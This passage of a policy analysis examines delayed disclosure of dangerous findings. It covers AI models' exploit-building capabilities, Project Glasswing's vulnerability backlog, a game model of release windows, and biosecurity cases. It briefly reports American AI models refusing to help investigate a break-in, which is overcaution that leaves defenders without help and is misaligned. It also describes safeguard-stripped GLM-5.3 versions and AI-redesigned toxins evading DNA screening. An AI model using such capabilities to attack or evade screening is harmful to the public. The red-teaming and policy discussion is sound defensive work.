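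The estimated lag also depends on which closed model the tester chooses. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures. By those figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, which would mean no lag. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

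The two tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, measure different skills. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the IT company noze, explains that CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, which is easier than finding a new one. Scores also depend heavily on how much information the model is given. In CyberGym's original paper, one older model succeeded 3% of the time with the least information and 17% with the most. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code.

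CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench in July. If Z.ai's scores are comparable to the governments' scores, GLM-5.3 was almost level with Mythos Preview and well behind Mythos 5. The scores may well be comparable, because Z.ai's figures for two earlier open models nearly match the governments' figures, though Z.ai could have copied those figures from the published results.

An average can also obscure when models gain a new ability. In July, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It also got further than GLM-5.2 through The Last Ones, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But Kimi K3 never took full control of the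 target program on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from August, took the Kimi K3 result as a sign that open models might be less of a threat than people feared. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits for flaws in the same benchmark. An average score is therefore little reassurance to a finder whose secret depends on a rare skill. She needs to know whether any open model can do her particular task, and a single release can change the answer.

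Open models can also make existing capabilities much cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at their developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore search about 45 programs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of searching one with Claude Opus 4.5. Dahlman saw the cost of searches as a protection, but it weakens as prices fall.

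### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release. The company gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in critical software. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same abilities eventually and wanted to give the defenders a head start.

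Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to release the weights two weeks later, which would have been 28 August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Z.ai released them in August, after the two-week delay. If the release was on 28 August, it came 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. The real lag is somewhat longer, because Anthropic must have had the model before announcing it.

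On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of the new model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that "those models have now arrived." On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the models were equally good and every attempt were independent, luck would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The attempts were probably not independent, because each model made ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, and a model that can exploit a flaw once will often manage it again. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that Mythos Preview was better at this task.

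Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks from its own collection, in which a model had to take control of a running program. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also failed every task. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence on their own. If two equally good models had four successes between them, one of the two would get all four about one time in eight.

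Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and customers who worry about GLM-5.3 may buy Claude instead. Anthropic also wants governments to test highly capable models independently, including future open-weight ones. Both interests give it a reason to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. But it also admitted that a model anyone can download had almost matched one it had considered too dangerous to sell, which is awkward for a company whose business depends on having better models.

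CAISI, which has no product to sell, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, but put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic said its own findings broadly agreed with CAISI's. The estimate fits Anthropic's comparison, because four months before the end of August was the end of April, three weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. American companies had released better models in the meantime. A detail found with Mythos Preview in April had therefore lost much of its protection by September, but one that needed a model from August might have several months left.

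Irregular's results suggest a longer lag on complicated attacks. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although The Straits Times notes that the tests weren't identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed model that completed 12 of 12.

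Irregular compared GLM-5.3's results with a progression it had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is near the beginning of that progression, it could be up to eight months behind on long attacks. That would match UK AISI's results, where the lag was also longer on the simulated network than on short exercises.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that partial disclosure now protects less than it did. A researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of the researcher's time. This was a single trial, and an Anthropic researcher presumably knows how to set one up. But if less experienced people can do the same, a description of a flaw becomes almost as useful to them as a ready-made exploit. Publishing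 the general method while withholding the working exploit would then delay them only briefly.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai said it held back the weights to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Selected launch partners received access first, and the company planned to widen the group gradually. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Other customers could use the hosted model during those two weeks, so the delay applied mainly to the weights.

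Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks. Critics replied that safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after the release.

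The critics were proved right within days, when several developers published versions with weakened safeguards. The safeguards may still stop people who use Z.ai's own service or run the original copy, but they do little against attackers, who can download an altered version without knowing how to make one.

A short delay could also have given defenders time to repair flaws before the model became public, but two weeks is not long for that. Even Project Zero's shortest planned deadline gives a vendor 30 days to fix an ordinary flaw. Much of the work remained on 18 August, when noze counted 2,436 flaws on Z.ai's register. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and kept the other 2,383 under embargo. Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding these flaws, though outside organisations submitted most of them and one security company submitted 56%. If the models did most of the searching, releasing the GLM-5.3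 weights would weaken the embargoes, because anyone with the weights could look for the same flaws in the same open-source projects.

The end of the capability lag usually comes as a surprise, but the two weeks' warning at least let anyone who knew of an unpublished flaw know roughly when attackers would get a much better tool. A vendor with a nearly finished repair had a good reason to release it before 28 August. Other developers of open-weight models could give the same warning, ideally more than two weeks ahead.

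Z.ai defended the release by arguing that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams need advanced tools too, and that companies with closed models share theirs with only a few. The model-sharing company Hugging Face gave this argument some support when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both may be right, because an open release gives attackers and poorly funded defenders the model on the same day.

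A commentary published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should put more effort into securing their systems and prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on restricting such models for ever, but a weaker one to a delay, which can succeed even if every attacker eventually has the model, as long as defenders repair enough first.

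### GPT-2 and its replication

OpenAI had tried a much longer staged release in 2019. It published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The two Brown University students released their copy of the largest version in August, about six months after OpenAI's first announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

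OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, partly to provide a complete example of a staged release. In November it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, though it acknowledged it couldn't be aware of every threat.

That finding doesn't show that the delay worked. There may have been no visible misuse before August because of the delay, or because the people who could have misused the model weren't interested. The months after August are more informative, because anyone could then download the students' version. If secrecy had been preventing a surge of fake news, some of it should have appeared by November. OpenAI saw no such surge, which suggests that withholding the largest version had prevented little harm, although two months is a short time and fake text is hard to trace to a particular model.

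## What defenders do with the time

The third premise in the case for delay is that someone will use the time to reduce the harm. Anthropic tested this premise publicly and on a large scale in 2026.

### The usable head start

Defenders who get a new model first can't count on the whole capability lag, because their own work takes up part of it. The usable head start is what remains:

usable head start = capability lag − (time to find the flaws + time to write the fixes + time to get them installed)

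If the result is positive, nearly everyone has the fix before attackers have an equally good model. If it is negative, it shows how many days late the last users are. The table lists the result in days for three kinds of software.

| | Browser that updates itself | Ordinary business software | Factory equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Finding the flaws | 30 | 30 | 30 |
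| Writing and testing the fixes | 14 | 14 | 60 |
| Getting them installed | 14 | 63 | 365 |
| Usable head start | 62 | 13 | −335 |

The 120-day lag is roughly CAISI's estimate for cyber skills. The 63 days is an average repair time for the software industry, which *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) takes from a security company's report. The other numbers are assumptions for illustration. The factory installs updates only at its yearly shutdown. The fix would have been available for only 30 days when attackers got the model, so if factories spread their shutdowns evenly over the year, only about 8% would have installed it by then.

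Defenders also need time to fix each flaw after it is found. In the browser example, the developer needs 28 days to write a fix and get it to users, so a flaw found after day 92 can't be fixed before the details are released. Even this formula is optimistic, because it treats the installation period as safe. If a factory takes a year to install a patch, attackers have a year to work backwards from the patch to the flaw.

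In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, described a related idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. She argued that society should use this period to prepare for when everyone has the capability, because nobody can stop it spreading for ever. The buffer covers the whole lag, so even a factory with a negative head start has one. The factory can use the time for protection that doesn't need a patch, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet. Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, recommends secure default settings, multi-factor login and thorough logs, because they "improve security without depending on any single patch landing in time".

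### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company said the model's hacking skills had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without specific training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6 on exploiting flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so neither figure measures how often either model could break into a real user's computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

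The company withheld the model, and it also withheld the details of nearly every flaw the model had found, because over 99% had no patch yet. Carlini and colleagues therefore described only a few repaired flaws in full, including one that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. They wrote about the rest in general terms, often without naming the program.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026); a later progress report has the same title). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

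On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight model that Anthropic considered comparable, GLM-5.3, came out less than three months later, so any partner who had planned on at least six months had only about half that time.

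The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla is good evidence for the third premise because it owns the code, employs people to fix it and can send updates straight to users. But Anthropic gave no total for the flaws its partners had fixed, so Mozilla's success may not be typical.

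### Finding and fixing in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it published more of the results from this scan. In the table, a candidate is anything a Claude model flagged, before anyone checked it.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Confirmed by reviewers | Reported to maintainers | Known patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Thousands | – | – | Under 1% of candidates |
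| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,726 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | – | – | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

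The May report shows backlogs at each stage between finding a serious flaw and patching it. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 candidate flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them, found that 1,587 were real, and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and 75 of those had patches.

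Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By 20 August, the 90 days had run out for the flaws reported by 22 May, so the first reason no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, they would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share may be higher, partly because some of the May reports may have been duplicates.

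Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, the same time the browser example allows. That average is probably too low, because the programme was only weeks old and a flaw that would take three months to patch couldn't yet have been included.

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers released about three known patches a day while Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 21 a day. At that pace, maintainers would take almost four years to release patches for the remaining reports. But some of those reports will need no patch. Outside firms had not checked the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, 63% of the total.

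Checking candidate flaws is slow too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. By early November there were nearly 38,000, of which people had reviewed 6,376. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the reviewed route. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic said limited capacity had held up many more. This delay uses up the head start before maintainers can begin work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had presumably found those flaws first.

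The dashboard shows more repairs than the ledger behind it, which lists individual findings. In November the dashboard counted 629 patches. Garrity counted only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The totals for reports are nearly the same, with 5,087 on the dashboard and 5,083 in the ledger, so the ledger is probably just slow to record repairs. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count.

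On 16 November Anthropic disclosed that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after its 90-day deadline. It didn't say how many, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers had known about these flaws since mid-August or earlier, and attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 since the end of August. For any of these flaws that was still unpatched, defenders' head start had probably run out, and users still didn't know they needed to protect themselves.

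Anthropic had reasons to wait. Publishing many unpatched flaws on one day would have given attackers a list of targets, and some maintainers may have been close to a fix. But a maintainer who sees deadlines pass without publication has less reason to hurry next time, and Anthropic was about to shorten those deadlines.

### Proving a finding before revealing it

During an embargo, outsiders have to take the finder's word for what she found. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details, and that something about the data seemed wrong. A finder can answer part of this complaint by publishing a cryptographic hash of her report.

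A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can quickly compute the string from the document, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that produces the same string. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a completely different string, which begins ef537f25.

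The student could use a hash in four steps.

1. She writes down the buttons that produce free lemonade, with the date.
2. She computes the hash of that document and publishes only the hash.
3. When the owners have repaired their machines, she publishes the document.
4. Anyone who doubts her computes the document's hash and compares it with the one she published earlier.

If she has changed a single letter in the meantime, the two hashes won't match. A short document needs more care because people can guess it. If she had hashed only "The fault is in the Fizzomat 3", a rival could hash the same sentence with each drinks machine's name in turn until one matched. She can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it.

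In April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes for reports and exploits, including some for web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptographic software. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic has since opened a ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. The text behind each hash would be very hard to guess, because it is a long record with the project's name, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

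The ledger shows the details of each finding in stages. At first it shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer, the ledger adds the status and severity, and when the disclosure period ends, it adds the project and the kind of flaw. Anyone can then download the record and check it. These stages are close to the four levels of detail, except that the severity is released before the name of the affected program.

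A matching hash shows only that the finder had the document when the hash appeared. It doesn't show that the document is any good, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their hashed files "could be empty". It may not confirm the date beside it either, because the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. Garrity noted in September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates. If an entry dated June didn't appear until August, outsiders can be sure only that the record existed by August. A finder who wants to prove an earlier date should post the hash somewhere she doesn't control on the day she computes it.

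A hash can't show that a flaw is severe either, only that Claude rated it critical in June. Among flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but the outside reviewers in May had also accepted fewer than two-thirds of the model's high and critical ratings.

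Outsiders also can't tell from hashes how much the finder has left out. Anthropic's ledger covers fewer than a fifth of the candidates on its dashboard. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of conflicting claims and reveal only the one that proves correct. For example, someone could publish separate hashes of all three possible results the night before a football match, then reveal only the right one the next day. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash from the ledger, so outsiders can count the ones it hasn't explained. By November the company had withdrawn 419 entries and marked 1,654 as duplicates. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public never sees what the record contained.

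### Large firms and small maintainers

Apple and Microsoft could use Mythos Preview in April, but a volunteer maintaining a small program was more likely to receive a report of a bug it had found than to have access to it. Z.ai made this complaint when it announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic had conceded much of the point in June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access or were about to get it.

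Starting with large firms makes sense because they protect the most people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Apple fixes a flaw in its phone software, phone owners benefit even if they have never heard of Glasswing. But this doesn't help people who depend on small suppliers. They could even be worse off for a while if a partner fixes a shared component first, because attackers may learn of the flaw from the public patch while everyone else's copy still has it.

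Anthropic's own scans of more than 1,000 small projects may have given them some of the benefit, but the scans mostly gave volunteers more to do. Over three weeks in May, companies used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. By then, maintainers had released 97 known patches for the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The two groups of flaws may also have differed in difficulty. Still, anyone could buy the model the companies used, so their main advantage seems to have been their paid staff.

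The best response would therefore be to give small projects more help with repairs. If the organisations had divided the $4 million in donations equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, each project would have got less than $6,000. The $100 million in free use of the model is much larger, but it pays for computing, and the backlog was in human review. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

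In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers ask. This gives maintainers access to the company's strongest models, but no person checks the findings before they receive them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. An earlier batch of five had contained one real vulnerability. Experts have searched curl for years, so false alarms are probably more common there than in a neglected program. Still, each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a repair.

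Free scanning improves on the earlier reports because maintainers can decline it and its unchecked findings carry no deadline. A volunteer who is already behind can therefore put off reviewing them, but an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit the same flaws in the meantime.

### How long to keep a model back

Landolt and colleagues treat the choice of a head start as a game between three players. A lab has a new model, a defender wants to repair flaws, and an attacker wants to exploit them. The lab moves first and chooses a window of *W* weeks in which only the defender has the model. If *W* is zero, both get the model at the same time. The lab can also withhold it from both for the whole 48-week game.

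The defender and the attacker then race. Each week, they can each attempt one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on their model. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and then wait nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Each week the attacker uses the exploit, it does damage in proportion to the share of users who are still unprotected.

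If a step succeeds with probability *k* each week, it takes 1/*k* weeks on average. The paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview therefore give these average times for a single flaw.

| What the lab does with Mythos Preview | Defender releases a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it from both, who use Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Gives it to both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
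| Gives it to the defender first | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The attacker is ahead in the first two rows because he has fewer steps to complete. If both sides get a better model, the attacker speeds up more than the defender, and users install patches no faster than before. Landolt and colleagues compare this to a Red Queen's race, in which everyone runs to stay in the same place. The defender usually finishes first only in the third row.

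A longer window costs the lab money, so the lab chooses the length in weeks, *W*, that maximises *u*(*W*) − *cW*, where *u* measures how well the defender does and *c* is the weekly cost of holding the model back. With two flaws to repair, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. That window reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 when attackers and defenders received the model at the same time.

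The conclusion that early release to defenders helps them is believable, but the mathematical model's assumptions almost guarantee it. In that model, the attacker can never do more damage with a worse AI model, so a longer window can only help the defender, and its only drawback is the cost *c*. The more useful result is that giving everyone a better AI model at the same time does little for defenders. This result depends on defenders having more steps to complete, which the Glasswing figures support.

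The 24-week figure deserves much less trust. Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them in five roles, such as malware specialist and compliance officer, after showing each role the results of public tests. The panel estimated, for instance, that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 26% chance each week of turning a known flaw into an exploit, against 14% with Opus 4.6. When the researchers varied the estimates at random, an early release to defenders was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models. But they based the size of the variations on how much the five roles disagreed. Because one model played all five, the roles could share an error, and this check wouldn't reveal it.

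The researchers also chose the cost *c*. They had no public data for it, so they tried many values, found the range in which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum, and picked a value inside that range. They acknowledge that a different value would give a different window. A different number of flaws would also change the window. With only one flaw to repair, the best window was 12 weeks, but Project Glasswing had thousands, and its maintainers couldn't work on all of them.

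They are probably too optimistic about how quickly users install the patch. They assume every user has it by day 63, which is the industry's average repair time. If users installed it at a steady rate until day 63, the average would be about 32 days. With a true average of 63 days, many users would be unprotected for longer than the model assumes.

The model also leaves out rival labs. Its attacker has to wait for the lab to release its new AI model, but real attackers can use another lab's. A 168-day window starting with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April would have ended on 22 September. If Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August as planned, a comparable model was available 25 days earlier.

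## Dangers that cannot be patched

The fourth premise in the case for delay is that publishing the details afterwards does more good than harm. This is usually easy to accept when a working fix exists, because attackers gain little from a flaw that most people have repaired. But some dangers have no fix. Nobody can update the human body to stop a toxin from working, or repair a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

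In the rule for waiting one more day, *N* is the number of people still unprotected, and it falls as users install the fix. Without a fix, *N* stays the same unless something else protects people, and under the rule the finder may have to wait for ever. She therefore needs to know what she is waiting for, because if she can't name anything, she is keeping the details secret permanently. For a biological finding, she might be waiting for a treatment, better screening by the companies that make DNA to order, or an institution that can decide who should see the details.

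The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the federal government, issued guidance in 2007 on communicating dual-use research, meaning research that people could also use to do harm. On timing, scientists could publish at once or defer publication until a clearly defined point when it would carry less risk. The board treated what to leave out and whom to show the research to as separate choices.

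### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams made altered bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

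In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. This advice concerned content, not timing, but it led to a delay because the journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

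They never found one. In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that publishing both papers in full after a further delay would be better than publishing parts of them quickly. At the end of March the board considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June, about four and six months after the board's first recommendation.

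No new vaccine or treatment arrived in those months, so the delay left people no better protected against the virus. It did produce better information and slightly stronger oversight of such research. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also heard more about how the findings could help people who monitor bird flu, and the US government issued a new oversight policy.

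The journals neither published at once nor waited for a point that anyone had defined, so the outcome matched neither of the board's options on timing. If the officials had found a way to share the details privately, the papers might have stayed redacted permanently. Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak or an attack to either paper since, but such events are so rare that this is weak evidence that publication was safe.

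### Botulinum toxin "type H"

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department reported a new botulinum toxin from bacteria that had infected a baby. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and the main drug treatment is an antitoxin, which must match the toxin's type. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, the US Army's antitoxin against all seven known types failed to protect mice from this one. By the usual criteria, that made it the first new type in four decades. Barash and Arnon called it type H and withheld its gene sequence until an antitoxin was available.

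This case fits the board's second option best of the three biological cases. The discoverers named the event they were waiting for, which would reduce the harm and which other scientists could work towards. It then turned out that a suitable antitoxin had probably existed all along.

The sequence became public in December 2014, when a team led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the bacterium. The toxin was a hybrid of types A and F. In 2015 researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it. Later work with laboratory-made antibodies supported this. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* found that one part of the toxin was unlike any known type, but that type A antitoxin still worked and type F antitoxin did not. By then the toxin had been called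 H, FA and HA.

The first tests may have failed because existing antitoxins work poorly against this toxin. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that they are 20 to more than 500 times less efficient against it than against the standard toxins, depending on the product. A dose large enough for an ordinary case could therefore have no visible effect in a mouse. This also makes the release condition ambiguous, because it is debatable whether an antitoxin is "available" if doctors would need 500 times as much of it. The finders could have avoided this by specifying a dose that must work.

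Withholding the sequence also made the claim harder to check. The review *Genomes, neurotoxins and biology of Clostridium botulinum Group I and Group II* listed seven confirmed toxin types and described type H as still awaiting verification. A team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the CDC published its study of the purified toxin, *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016), 28 months after the first announcement.

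The missing sequence can't explain all of that time. Testing an antitoxin requires the toxin, which few laboratories are allowed to handle. But the sequence clearly shows that the toxin is partly type A, so outsiders with the sequence would have known which antitoxin to try first. The discoverers were withholding the sequence until there was a treatment, but releasing it could have helped others discover that one already existed.

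The alarming first account also kept circulating after the correction. *The Use of Botulinum Toxin for the Treatment of Chronic Joint Pain*, a later review for doctors, still said that safety concerns had kept the sequence of type H secret and that people considered it the deadliest substance in the world. Someone who announces that they are keeping a discovery secret should put as much effort into announcing when the secrecy ends.

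### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Scientists can order genes from companies that make DNA. Many of these companies use screening software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft wondered whether AI could rewrite a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognised it. Their first study, a technical report dated 27 October 2023, was a case study for a workshop at the University of Washington.

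Researchers used AI to redesign ricin, a poison from castor beans, and asked four DNA companies to screen the resulting DNA sequences. Virtually all the sequences passed, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). At a workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told the researchers they probably didn't want to distribute the paper.

The team took the advice and treated the finding as a software flaw. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that they worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for 10 months, and delayed publication until protective measures were in place and widely adopted. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, joined them. *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025, just over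 23 months after the technical report.

The repair therefore took up less than half of the delay. The delay also included time for the companies to adopt the repair, for the team to consult at length about what to publish, and for *Science* to review the paper. Throughout, other people could have rediscovered the problem by trying the same experiment, because the design tools were open source, as Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* acknowledges.

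For the full study, the team generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software recognised nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned proteins, and that average detection rose to 72% after the upgrades. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives 97% instead, and Science News also reports that the software missed about 3%.

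The 97% and 72% figures probably count different sets of designs. Horvitz's summary, *The Paraphrase Project*, describes the improvement as applying to designs more likely to work like the natural protein. If the 97% counts only those designs and the 72% counts every design, most of the designs the patched software misses probably wouldn't work. The team could only estimate which designs would work, because nobody made any of the proteins.

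A 3% miss rate would be poor for a public chatbot, since an attacker can send it thousands of prompts. It is less of a problem for a DNA company, because a customer who kept ordering redesigned toxins would trigger an alarm almost every time, and the company would have the customer's name and address.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether four of the patched tools could also recognise short pieces of a redesigned gene. Two did so reliably, even for pieces as short as those that screening should catch by October 2026 under US guidance. The third missed too many and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though other versions of both did better. The sample contained only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length, so the results don't measure overall detection. Several of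 the researchers work for companies that make or use such software.

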